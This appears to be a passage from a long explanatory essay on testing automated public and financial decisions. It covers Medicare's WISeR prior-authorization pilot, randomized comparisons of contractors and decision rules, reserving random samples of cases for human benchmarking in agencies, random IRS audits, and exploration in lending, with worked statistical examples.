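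CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the process. A doctor who plans one of the treatments sends the patient's records to the company, which should normally answer within three days. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without making a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

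The company earns a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. According to a statement published by Courthouse News, this share can be as high as 20 percent. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such incentive because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

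For example, a treatment might cost Medicare $2,000 on average (an invented figure). If the regional contractor used to refuse 3 percent of these claims as medically unnecessary, CMS subtracts 3 percent from the savings, which leaves $1,940. A company with a 20 percent share then earns $388 for a refusal that stands. CMS pays less to companies that decide late or inaccurately, but a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records described in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), so the company would still earn at least $349.

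CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the scheme discourages wrongful refusals because a company earns at most one payment per patient for each treatment, covers the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the doctor or patient gets the refusal reversed. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the pilot. These rules give companies a good reason to avoid refusals that a doctor would successfully contest. But if the patient gives up after a refusal, only an audit could make the company lose its payment.

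### Refusals, delays and warnings

Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A Washington Post analysis found that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 percent after human review, compared with 92 percent in private Medicare plans nationally. AASM, a society for sleep medicine, repeats these figures from EFF's complaint. The national comparison is uneven because CMS chose the pilot's treatments for their history of misuse, so we would expect more refusals in the pilot.

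Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems. The table is based on Hanson's account of the letters and replies, and on the American College of Radiology's (ACR) list of contractors.

| State | Company | Problem CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Technical faults after a late start, with no effect on clinical review; met deadlines from February 28 |
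| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; had fixed most of the causes |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal not working after an extended deadline | None released |
| Washington | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |
| Oklahoma | Humata | No letter among those released | – |
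| Texas | Cohere | No letter among those released | – |

One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete. Hanson observes that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. CMS declined to comment on the lawsuit to Courthouse News, but it says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot applies existing coverage rules and protects patients from unnecessary procedures that can cause pain, bleeding or infection.

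### How companies got their states

CMS originally planned to choose one company for each of four regions. It judged applications on their completeness and quality, and asked applicants which regions they preferred. It eventually chose six companies, each working in what CMS calls "an assigned state". There is no mention of a lottery in its published rules. CMS chose the states deliberately, and its stated reasons include "comparison feasibility", the volume of services and geographic diversity.

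CMS has promised an independent evaluation of the pilot's effect on cost and quality. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that the research firm Mathematica won the work in December 2025 for up to $12 million. The request for applications gives no study design, but CMS's interest in feasible comparisons suggests that evaluators will compare the pilot states with similar states outside it.

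Such a comparison could estimate the effect of the whole pilot, including the delays, the paperwork and the treatments that doctors no longer request. Congress and CMS need that estimate to decide whether to expand the pilot. In an encouraging precedent cited by CMS, a 2021 evaluation by Asher, Contreary and colleagues of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But comparing states can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effects of everything else the pilot changed. It also can't separate a company's performance from the circumstances of its state, because each state has only one company.

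### Why refusal rates don't show who is wrong

If one company refuses 50 percent of its requests and another refuses 30 percent, the stricter company may be wrongly denying care, or the more lenient one may be approving useless treatment. Both could also be right, because they review different requests. Patients in one state may be sicker, or its clinics may recommend injections more readily. Coverage rules for some treatments also differ by region, and the pilot includes skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, in only some of its states.

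Doctors also respond to refusals. Suppose the doctors in one state send 1,000 requests a month, of which 600 are clearly justified and 400 are doubtful, and the company refuses all the doubtful ones. Its refusal rate is 40 percent. After a few months, the doctors stop sending 300 of the doubtful requests. The company now refuses 100 of 700 requests, or 14 percent. It looks more generous, but its standard has not changed, and it still approves 600 requests a month.

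Exemptions, by contrast, can raise a company's refusal rate even if it treats every request as before. CMS planned to exempt doctors who win approval for at least 90 percent of their requests, which would leave only doctors with weaker approval records still having to file. The National Law Review advises doctors in Washington to check whether Virtix has already exempted them.

### A hypothetical lottery between two companies

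In a hypothetical design with invented numbers, CMS has two companies review requests in the same state. Doctors send 20,000 requests, each for a different patient, to the regional contractor, which randomly assigns each one to a company. The routing seems manageable because one regional contractor, Noridian, already serves both Arizona and Washington, where different companies review the requests.

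Each request should be randomly assigned to a contractor after the doctor files it. That way, the doctor decides whether to file without knowing which contractor will review the request, so any requests that doctors have given up on filing are missing equally from both groups. Each patient should also stay with the same contractor. Otherwise, a doctor could resubmit a request until it reached the more lenient one.

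| | Company A | Company B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Refused | 5,000 (50%) | 3,000 (30%) | 20 points |
| Patients later admitted to a hospital | 600 (6.0%) | 560 (5.6%) | 0.4 points |

If the 2,000 additional refusals account for the 40 additional patients in the hospital, we can divide as we did with the patent examiners:

0.4 / 0.20 = 2.0 percentage points

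In other words, refusal would send two more people to the hospital for every 100 patients whose approval depends on the company.

But chance alone could produce a difference of 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.060 × 0.940 / 10,000 + 0.056 × 0.944 / 10,000) = 0.0033

or 0.33 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.65 points. Dividing this by 0.20 as well gives a margin of about 3.2 points for the effect of a refusal. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to 5.2 points. At one end, refusals protect patients from harmful procedures, as CMS hopes. At the other, they put about one in every 19 of these patients in the hospital.

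A useful answer would require roughly ten times as many requests. With 200,000, the margin falls to about 1.0 point, so an estimate of 2.0 would have a range of 1 to 3. About 107,000 requests would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 2 points, but the margin would still be 1.4 points. The gap between the companies' refusal rates affects precision even more than the number of requests does. If the companies refused 45 and 35 percent of requests, every margin would double, and the trial would need four times as many requests for the same precision. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, so a trial of 200,000 seems possible across several states, though probably not within one small state.

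Measuring pain instead could reduce the number of patients needed, since few patients go to the hospital and many of the treatments are mainly meant to relieve pain. Suppose all 20,000 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The margin for the effect of a refusal would be about 0.35 points, which is small enough to detect a moderate increase in pain. But Medicare would have to survey everyone, and patients who gave up on treatment may be harder to reach.

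### When one company is also slower

The calculation assumes exclusion, meaning here that the company affects the patient's health only by approving or refusing the request. WISeR's first months suggest many ways this could fail. In Washington, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell, Virtix let only the employee who had filed a request see its progress, so the case stalled when that person was away. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* recounts that physicians in Arizona obtained authorization from Zyter, but Medicare then refused to pay them because of a billing mismatch. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who unexpectedly learned during a trip to Oklahoma City that his spinal injection needed approval. He returned for it about a month later, and the two trips took 10 hours of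 travel. Because he did get the injection, a count of refusals would miss the delay and the extra trip.

Waiting can also harm health. Hospital leaders report that some patients have turned to opioids while waiting for pain treatment, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*.

If the stricter company in the example is also slower, the estimate counts harm from its delays as harm from refusals. If those delays put 0.4 percent of all its patients in the hospital, they explain the entire difference, and the formula still gives 2.0 even though refusals do no harm on average.

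The error can also make refusals look less harmful than they are. Suppose the lenient company is the slow one, and its delays put 0.3 percent of its patients in the hospital. Without the delays, its hospitalization rate would be 5.3 percent instead of 5.6, and the difference between the companies would be 0.7 points. The true effect of a refusal is therefore 3.5 points, but the formula again gives 2.0. A company could well be both lenient and slow. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and by March, Ohio doctors were complaining of waits of more than a month.

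Recording waiting times would show whether the companies also differ in speed, but two companies provide only one comparison, which isn't enough to separate the effect of refusal from the effect of delay. Separating them would take several companies with different combinations of speed and strictness, along with further assumptions about how the two effects combine.

### Randomizing only the decision rule

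CMS could avoid most of this trouble by having one company apply two decision rules, one strict and one lenient. The company would run both rules on every request, and a random draw would determine which decision takes effect. Doctors would use the same portal and forms under either rule, and the company would send every answer on the third day. An approved patient would then have the same experience under either rule. A refused patient might still face weeks of phone calls and resubmissions, but the estimate should include these because they result from the refusal.

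This design is also more precise, because the company knows what both rules recommend for each patient. Suppose the strict rule refuses everything the lenient rule refuses, plus another 20 percent of requests. The rules then give different results for 4,000 of the 20,000 patients, and the draw affects only them. About 2,000 of them are approved and the rest are refused. If 5 percent of the approved patients and 7 percent of the refused ones go to the hospital, the effect is 2.0 percentage points as before, but the margin of error is about 1.5 points instead of 3.2, because the other 16,000 patients no longer add noise. A margin of 1.0 would take about 41,000 requests instead of 200,000.

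The company could also test monotonicity by comparing the two rules' recommendations and counting how often the lenient rule refuses a request that the strict rule approves. Researchers could barely test monotonicity for patent examiners.

CMS would still need to randomize between companies if it wanted to choose one. Patients experience a company's delays as well as its refusals, so the relevant comparison is 6.0 against 5.6 percent. That comparison requires random assignment but not the exclusion assumption. The rule experiment, however, randomly refuses about 2,000 people whom the other rule would have approved. That is defensible only if there is real doubt about which rule better follows Medicare's coverage criteria.

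### Clinicians, resubmissions and appeals

Software in WISeR can't refuse a request without a clinician, so either experiment would measure the effect of decisions made by the software and a clinician together. If clinicians approve half of the requests that only the strict rule would refuse, the strict rule would lead to about 1,000 additional refusals instead of 2,000, and the margin of error would double to about 2.9 points. The estimate would also apply to a narrower group, the patients whose requests both the strict rule and the clinician would refuse.

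If clinicians almost always confirm the software's recommendation, the experiment comes close to measuring the software alone. But frequent agreement could mean either that the software is usually right or that the clinicians barely check it. EFF warns that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. CMS could test for this influence by hiding the recommendation from the clinician in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County trial did with its judge.

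Resubmissions raise the question of which refusal to count. Suppose doctors eventually overturn 60 percent of both companies' refusals. The final refusal rates would be 20 and 12 percent instead of 50 and 30, and the same difference in hospital admissions would give a much larger effect:

0.4 / 0.08 = 5.0 percentage points

This figure is correct only if a refusal that the company later reverses does no harm, which is unlikely for a patient who spent the weeks in between in pain. Counting the initial refusal avoids this assumption and gives the average effect of everything that follows it, including late treatment or none. But the result then depends on how easy it is to resubmit a request. If CMS made resubmitting easier, initial refusals would probably do less harm, even if the software and the clinicians decided exactly as before.

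Formal appeals cover even fewer patients. Under the pilot's rules, a patient or doctor can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. A doctor who expects Medicare to deny the treatment as medically unnecessary must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. Patients who can't risk the bill are likely to go without the treatment, so they would have no denied claim to appeal. A company's reversal rate would leave them out, but a randomized comparison would include them because Medicare would still have a record if they later went to the hospital.

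## The proposal to reserve a random sample of cases for human decision

A lottery between two Medicare contractors would compare one company's system with another's. An agency that is replacing its own staff with software can run a simpler lottery, in which it reserves a random sample of cases for staff to decide and compares their decisions with the software's. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) calls this prospective benchmarking. The reserved sample can show how often the software and the staff disagree, and about which people. Finding out which decisions are right takes more work, and for some decisions a reserved sample can't settle it.

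### Why lawsuits and public comment fall short

Engstrom and Ho studied AI in US federal agencies for an official advisory body. One of their main examples is the Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits. It uses a model to pick out claims that are very likely to succeed, so staff can grant them quickly. It also uses a program called Insight to flag errors in judges' draft decisions.

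Hardly anyone has a reason to challenge the quick-grant model in court. Claimants it selects get their money sooner. Those it doesn't select usually receive back pay if they eventually win, and if they lose, they will contest the denial rather than the model. Even when a case reaches a court, the judge normally corrects one error for one person. In Arkansas, a legal aid lawyer obtained a 21-page printout of the algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm, but did so because the state had not properly notified people of the change.

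Agencies could instead publish a system in advance and invite comments, as they do with regulations. Engstrom and Ho object that this is slow, that the model may have changed by the time the agency uses it, and that people can't tell from the code how staff will treat the model's output. An overworked judge may accept whatever the software recommends. Decisions would then become more consistent, and the agency could mistake that for improvement.

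### What agencies would reserve

Under the proposal, Social Security would switch Insight off for a random set of cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission would have investigators work some cases without risk scores, and the patent office would turn off an AI trademark search for some applications. Each agency would compare the results with those from cases where staff had the tool. At present, Social Security judges another tool, which groups similar cases, by comparing branches that chose to use it with branches that refused. The whole difference could be due to better managers in the branches that chose it.

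The agency would keep reserving cases after launch, because a model can get worse as claims change or as applicants learn to game it. An agency that buys software it can't inspect could also write a benchmark into the contract.

Engstrom and Ho want agencies, courts and the public to be able to use the results. They are less definite about what should follow from a discrepancy, and they leave open how many cases to reserve and who would decide to revise or withdraw a tool. They doubt that agencies will volunteer, because officials prefer to publicize successes. Congress or the president could require benchmarking, and courts could treat decisions made with an untested system as arbitrary. Without such pressure, an agency could collect alarming figures and not act on them.

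### Evaluation as due process

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the US Constitution already supports this proposal. The government must follow fair procedures before it takes away a benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a wrongful loss, including how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk. Judges cannot weigh the risk without knowing the system's error rate.

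The evidence suggests that agencies often don't know how accurate their automated systems are. Wisconsin used a machine-learning model to clear a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. The model could release a held payment or leave the case to staff, but it could not deny a claim. It cleared the backlog in a month, and an official said it "made no mistakes". But state auditors put its weekly error rate at between 5.5 and 26.8 percent over six months, and found that the agency had tested its accuracy only at the start. We can't tell whether staff would have done better. The closest federal figure for human decisions is an error rate of 29 to 33 percent, but that also counts faults such as an inadequate explanation. If the agency had reserved a random sample of claims for staff to decide, it could have measured the error rates of both the model and the staff on the same claims.

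Ho and colleagues also tested the unemployment chatbots of 25 states. Fourteen gave a helpful answer about how to file a claim, eight about which documents to bring, and six about whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions. The five chatbots that used generative AI did better, but one of them, Florida's, answered that earnings of $7,000 were too low to meet a requirement that works out to $4,500. The final tests were in July 2025. Newer models may well avoid such mistakes, but a state has to test its own chatbot to find out.

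The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has tested its telephone help line for decades. In 1987, GAO found that staff gave wrong or incomplete answers 38 percent of the time. The IRS disputed GAO's methods and built its own test the next year, which GAO validated. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, though callers waited longer and fewer got through. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and about 91 percent of its answers on tax law in 2023 were accurate. The testing may not have caused the improvement, but without it nobody would have known about the errors or the progress.

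In 1989 the IRS tried software that prompted its help line staff with questions to ask callers, and accuracy seemed to rise by 21 percent. GAO pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS did more testing.

Both automated and human systems can violate due process. Michigan's fraud-detection software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and a state court found that it violated the state constitution. Missouri kept an understaffed food-assistance office where applicants could not get the interview they needed, and a federal judge ordered the state to report on its performance. Engstrom (2024) warns in *The Automated State* that agencies may avoid useful technology if only software faces scrutiny. Ho and colleagues share this concern. They want the amount of testing to depend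 on the stakes, with room for small pilots, and they concede that no current law explicitly requires a comparison with human decisions. A reserved sample partly addresses the concern because it tests the staff as well as the software.

### Drawing and deciding the cases

Engstrom and Ho leave the details to agencies. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. After a person files, an ordinary random-number generator draws the case with a known probability. (A language model should not make the draw, because its choice could depend on what is in the file.)
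2. The software processes the case as usual, and the agency stores the answer where staff can't see it.
3. A randomly chosen officer decides the case, and that decision takes effect.
4. For some cases, a second officer decides again, without knowing either earlier answer.
5. The agency compares the answers, and counts separately the cases that only the software would refuse and those that only the officer would refuse.

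Agencies can hide a machine's answer from staff without much trouble. Engstrom describes how child protection staff who answer calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a family's risk score, but the caseworkers who visit the home do not. The county wants to keep predictions from coming true because caseworkers believe them.

The agency could let the software's decision stand and have the officer decide only for the record, so that applicants don't have to wait for an officer. But officers may take less care over decisions that don't count. Letting the officer's decision take effect restores the overlap that disappears when one fixed system decides every case. The agency can then also compare the later income or health of everyone in the reserved group with that of everyone else. This comparison measures the effect of the whole change from staff to software, including any difference in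 speed.

### How large a sample

Suppose an agency reserves 1,000 cases, and the officer and the software disagree in 10 percent of them. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. That is precise enough for most purposes. But if 50 of those cases come from a small group, such as applicants who need an interpreter, and the rate for them is also 10 percent, the margin for the group is 8.3 points. The true rate could be 2 percent or 18 percent.

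The agency can sample more cases from the small group and keep the total at 1,000. It then has to weight the group at its true share of 5 percent when it calculates the overall rate.

| How the agency draws 1,000 cases | Cases from the small group | Margin for the group | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50 | 8.3 points | 1.9 points |
| More from the small group | 384 | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

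The overall figure becomes only slightly less precise, but people in the small group are now about 12 times as likely as others to be in the reserved sample. If officers are slower than the software, most of the delay falls on that group.

### When officers disagree with each other

Two officers given the same file sometimes disagree, so a 10 percent disagreement rate between the software and officers does not necessarily mean the software is performing badly. This variation between officers is called noise, and the duplicate decisions in step 4 measure it.

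Suppose all officers would agree on 80 percent of cases and split three to one on the rest. Two randomly chosen officers would then disagree in 37.5 percent of the split cases (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 7.5 percent of all cases. Software that always gave the majority's answer would disagree with a randomly chosen officer in a quarter of the split cases, or 5 percent of all cases. No software that always gives the same answer to the same file could disagree less often.

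More generally, software that always decides as most officers would will disagree with officers at least half as often as officers disagree with each other, but no more often. If the software disagrees with officers in 10 percent of cases and officers disagree with each other in 7.5 percent, the software must be going against what most officers would decide in some cases, and those cases deserve a closer look. A low disagreement rate doesn't show that the software always follows the majority, because it may still go against most officers in a few cases.

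The sample of duplicates must also be large. With 200 of them, the margin around 7.5 percent is 3.7 points, so the officers' true rate could easily be 10 percent too. Reducing the margin to 1.9 points would take about 740 duplicates. This is the most burdensome part of the procedure, since each duplicate takes an officer's time without deciding another case.

### Finding out who is right

Officers' decisions are a comparison and not the truth, so software that corrects their usual mistakes will look worse the more it improves.

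For disability claims and other decisions about present facts, an agency can ask a panel to review the cases where the officer and the software disagreed, without telling the panel which answer came from the software. Engstrom and Ho make a similar suggestion, that teams do the human reviews. Suppose the officers and the software disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the panel sides with the officer in 60 and with the software in 40. The software then made 20 more errors than the officers, a difference of 2.0 percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.0 points, so even a sample of 1,000 cases barely distinguishes their error rates.

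The panel should also reopen a random set of the 900 cases in which the software and the officer gave the same answer, because both may be wrong. If it finds 5 errors in 100 of these, we would expect about 45 in all 900. The software's error rate would then be 10.5 percent and the officers' 8.5 percent. An audit that looked only at disagreements would have estimated these rates at 6 and 4 percent.

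Careful reviewers also miss things. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate unreported income, then adjusts for what its examiners probably overlooked. GAO found that this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, trained examiners missed almost half of the loss, and the IRS had not analyzed why.

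### Keeping staff in practice

Staff may come to depend on the software, as in the trials of algorithmic advice, which would make it look better by comparison. Engstrom and Ho also warn that officers who are used to Insight may concentrate on the kinds of error it flags and overlook the rest. High agreement between the officers and the software would then conceal errors that both miss. They recommend using officers who had long experience before the software arrived, and they argue that deciding the reserved cases will preserve expertise.

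The first remedy works only until those officers retire. The second depends on how many cases the agency reserves. If an officer decides five cases a day, 1,000 cases a year would occupy one person. A sample large enough for the statistics may therefore be far too small to maintain a workforce that could take over if the software failed. The agency could rotate the cases among many officers, but then each would get little practice. Engstrom and Ho argue for this benefit but don't measure it, so an agency that relies on it should periodically test its officers on old cases with known answers.

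Officers may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might take unusual care over the reserved cases, and those who like the software might guess what it would decide. Engstrom and Ho reply that extra care is welcome because it uncovers errors that can be used to improve the software, and that officers who work in teams would find it harder to cheat. Extra care does help find errors, but it spoils the comparison between the software and ordinary human work, which is what people would get if the agency dropped the software.

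### People whom officers also refuse

No panel can settle disagreements about future conduct, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Suppose that in the 100 disagreements, officers approve 70 people the software would refuse and refuse 30 it would approve. The agency will learn how the 70 behave, but it won't learn about the 30 or anyone both would refuse. An officer also saw something promising in each of the 70, so they may behave better than others with similar scores.

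The agency can report bounds on the missing outcomes, as in the New York bail studies, or approve a random selection of the people who were refused. A reserved sample alone therefore suits disability claims better than loans.

### Whether the law allows it

Reserving a random sample means that similar people go through different procedures by chance. In the United States, someone who complains of being singled out, without alleging discrimination against a group, must show that the government treated them differently on purpose and had no rational basis for doing so. Checking whether new software makes mistakes seems like a rational basis that would be easy to defend. Federal law also forbids "arbitrary" agency action. Ho and colleagues cite an article by the law professors Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, who argue that randomized trials are compatible with this rule even though the assignment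 is arbitrary in the everyday sense.

People in the reserved group would also find it hard to argue that a human decision is unfair, since everyone got one before agencies adopted the software, but they could more reasonably complain about delay. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to approve the eligibility of routine visitor visa applicants before an officer makes the final decision. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (IRCC, 2022) reports that this step can be 87 percent faster with the software. A reserved applicant would lose some of that time. The delay may be a nuisance for a visitor, but a disabled person waiting for benefits may have to borrow money or go without, even if back pay arrives later. Agencies could reduce the harm by deciding reserved cases first and excluding emergencies from the sample.

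Oversampling is legally riskier if the small group is defined by race, because the agency would be using race to decide who gets the slower procedure. That could count as disparate treatment.

The strongest challenge might come from applicants outside the sample. If officers approve 40 percent of reserved applicants and the software approves 30 percent of the rest, anyone the software refused can cite a randomized comparison as evidence that a person might have approved them. Benchmarking could make courts more effective by providing this evidence, which also gives agencies another reason not to volunteer.

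### Random checks that agencies already run

Tax authorities have the longest experience with random checks. The IRS began random audits in 1964 and usually repeated them every three years, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007). The IRS ended that program after a study of 1988 returns. Laffie's *National Research Program* attributes the end to cost overruns and complaints that the audits were intrusive. GAO's *Tax Administration* describes plans for a successor that would review about 47,000 randomly selected returns for 2001 while limiting the burden on taxpayers. Examiners still chose face-to-face audits for nearly 90 percent of the returns and accepted only 5.5 percent as accurate without one.

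Starting in October 2007, the IRS randomly selected about 13,000 returns a year for audit, with no reason to suspect the taxpayers. LAist's *Random Tax Audits Return to the IRS* notes that many of them would face a more thorough audit than usual. The IRS uses the results to improve the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. Without the random sample, it could improve those formulas using only the returns they had already selected.

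Outsiders must be able to check the draw. The IRS selected the returns of former FBI leaders James Comey and Andrew McCabe for random audits, and many people suspected a political motive. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed But Not Politically Motivated* (2022) summarizes the official investigation, which concluded that the IRS had drawn its original samples at random and had controls against picking out particular people. An agency that reserves cases should keep a record that lets an outsider repeat the draw. This will matter more if software helps to choose the sample. GAO reports that the IRS was piloting AI to select returns for its random audits more efficiently. The results can still represent all taxpayers, but only if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance.

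US states review random samples of their food-assistance decisions. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 states handled nearly half of their denials improperly or without adequate notice. These reviews check decisions that have already been made, so they find errors but don't compare software's decisions with those of staff.

The Canadian immigration department (IRCC) comes closer to a reserved sample. Its software for work permits can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes continuing checks on whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the software. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that the department routinely compares its tools' results with applications that get a full human review. The department doesn't give a disagreement rate there or explain how it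 chooses the applications. If officers fully review only the harder applications, the two groups of applicants differ from the start. Choosing applications at random would fix this with little extra effort.

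## Lending: approving some refused applicants at random

When loan officers make the decisions, a lender learns by accident how some doubtful applicants repay, because one officer approves applicants whom another would refuse. A lender that replaces its officers with a single scoring model loses this information. The lender can recover some of it by deliberately approving some applicants the model would refuse, to see whether they repay. This is called exploration. It costs the lender money and may leave some borrowers worse off.

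### What loan officers' disagreements reveal

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender whose average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663 percent. Of these first loans, 35 percent ended in default. Each branch used a blind rotation to assign new applicants to loan examiners. Native-born applicants could get any examiner working that day, while immigrants got one of the examiners who shared their background. The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners. The most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to make a loan than the strictest.

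The exclusion restriction is unusually plausible here because examiners could only approve or refuse a loan. They met each applicant once, the law forbade them to give advice, and the lender fixed the interest rate and repayment schedule.

Dobbie and colleagues tested for bias by comparing the profits on marginal loans. If examiners hold immigrants to a higher standard, the immigrants they barely approve will be more profitable than the native-born applicants they barely approve. In an invented example, a strict examiner lends to 60 of every 100 applicants in each group and a lenient one lends to 70. Among immigrants, the strict examiner's loans earn £18,000 and the lenient examiner's earn £24,000, so the 10 additional loans earn an average of £600 each. Among native-born applicants, the totals are £18,000 and £19,000, an average of £100 for each additional loan. The strict examiner is therefore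 refusing immigrants who would earn the lender much more than the native-born applicants refused by the same examiner. Selective labels don't affect this calculation because the lender knows that its profit on a refused applicant is zero.

In the real data, marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones. Men and women did not differ significantly. Dobbie and colleagues attribute this bias to how the examiners were paid. Bonuses depended on defaults in the first few months, but the lender made most of its money later, when borrowers topped up their loans. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same long-run value. The bias disappeared when Dobbie and colleagues judged the examiners' decisions by early defaults.

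They also tested an algorithm that predicted long-run profit. They estimate that it would have earned the lender over 21 percent more per applicant and removed the bias. As in the New York bail studies, they had the algorithm choose among the people whom the most lenient examiner had approved. If the lender had then replaced its examiners with the algorithm, it could not have repeated this test, because applicants below the new cut-off would have no loan and therefore no record. Even the examiners' decisions provided no data on applicants below the lender's minimum credit score, because no examiner could approve them.

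An auditor can still submit test applications. In Chile, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned loan requests to men and women, who submitted them to bank loan officers. The women's requests were 18.3 percent less likely to succeed. If software makes the decision, the auditor could change the applicant's sex and run the file again. But this test finds no difference if the model doesn't use sex, even if its other inputs put women at a disadvantage. It also doesn't show who would have repaid.

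### What funded loans can and can't show

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had all the inputs to the platform's risk model, which outside researchers rarely get, and the repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019. The platform had estimated each borrower's race and sex from their name and location.

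If the platform prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Relative to other borrowers, the platform therefore seems to have undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk and overcharged women. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same inputs. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors, but fair-lending law prohibits lenders from using them this way.

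These results concern prices, not approvals. Coots and colleagues point out that if a lender refused a random subset of minority applicants and offered fair terms to the rest, its returns would still look equal. They had a second file of 125,345 applications, including refusals, but could not tell from it how the refused applicants would have repaid.

Lenders' own tests leave out the same people. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US financial institutions look for discrimination. Many institutions calculate an adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. One institution compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the differences between groups. But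 past default rates come from people who got loans. If the lender used to approve only the safest Black applicants, their past default rate is weak evidence of how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A lender that finds a disparity usually searches for a less discriminatory model. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining, while a few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those that predict almost as well. One engineer had never seen two institutions do this in exactly the same way. Lenders search mainly because a regulator might examine them. Without the legal risk, one lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review." That risk fell after the interviews, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. Courts have consistently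 found that the underlying law still prohibits disparate impact.

Refused applicants, whose repayment is not observed, often far outnumber funded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender. They contain 337,277 refused applications and 53,367 loans with a final outcome, and 16 percent of those loans defaulted. If LendingClub had funded everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2 to 89 percent. The two sets of records are also hard to compare, because a refused application lists the amount the person asked for, while a funded one may list a smaller amount that the lender was willing to provide.

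One alternative to approving refused applicants at random is to use a proxy, as the Australian bank study did. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses defaults on credit cards and other loans as a proxy for the missing mortgage outcomes. More than 90 percent of the mortgage applicants in its data had at least one loan product on their credit report. But a refusal may change how someone pays their other debts, for example if they keep renting at a higher monthly cost.

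### Exploration and inverse probability weighting

Suppose a model approves 10,000 applicants and refuses another 10,000. The lender draws 1 percent of the refused applicants at random and lends each of them $5,000. If 20 of these 100 borrowers default and the lender loses 60 percent of each defaulted loan, exploration costs

20 × $5,000 × 0.60 = $60,000

before interest. If the other 80 borrowers pay an average of $750 in interest, the lender gets this money back, apart from its funding and administrative costs. In that case the model was refusing people who, taken together, were not losing money for the lender.

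The 95 percent margin of error for the default rate among refused applicants is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.078

or 7.8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent.

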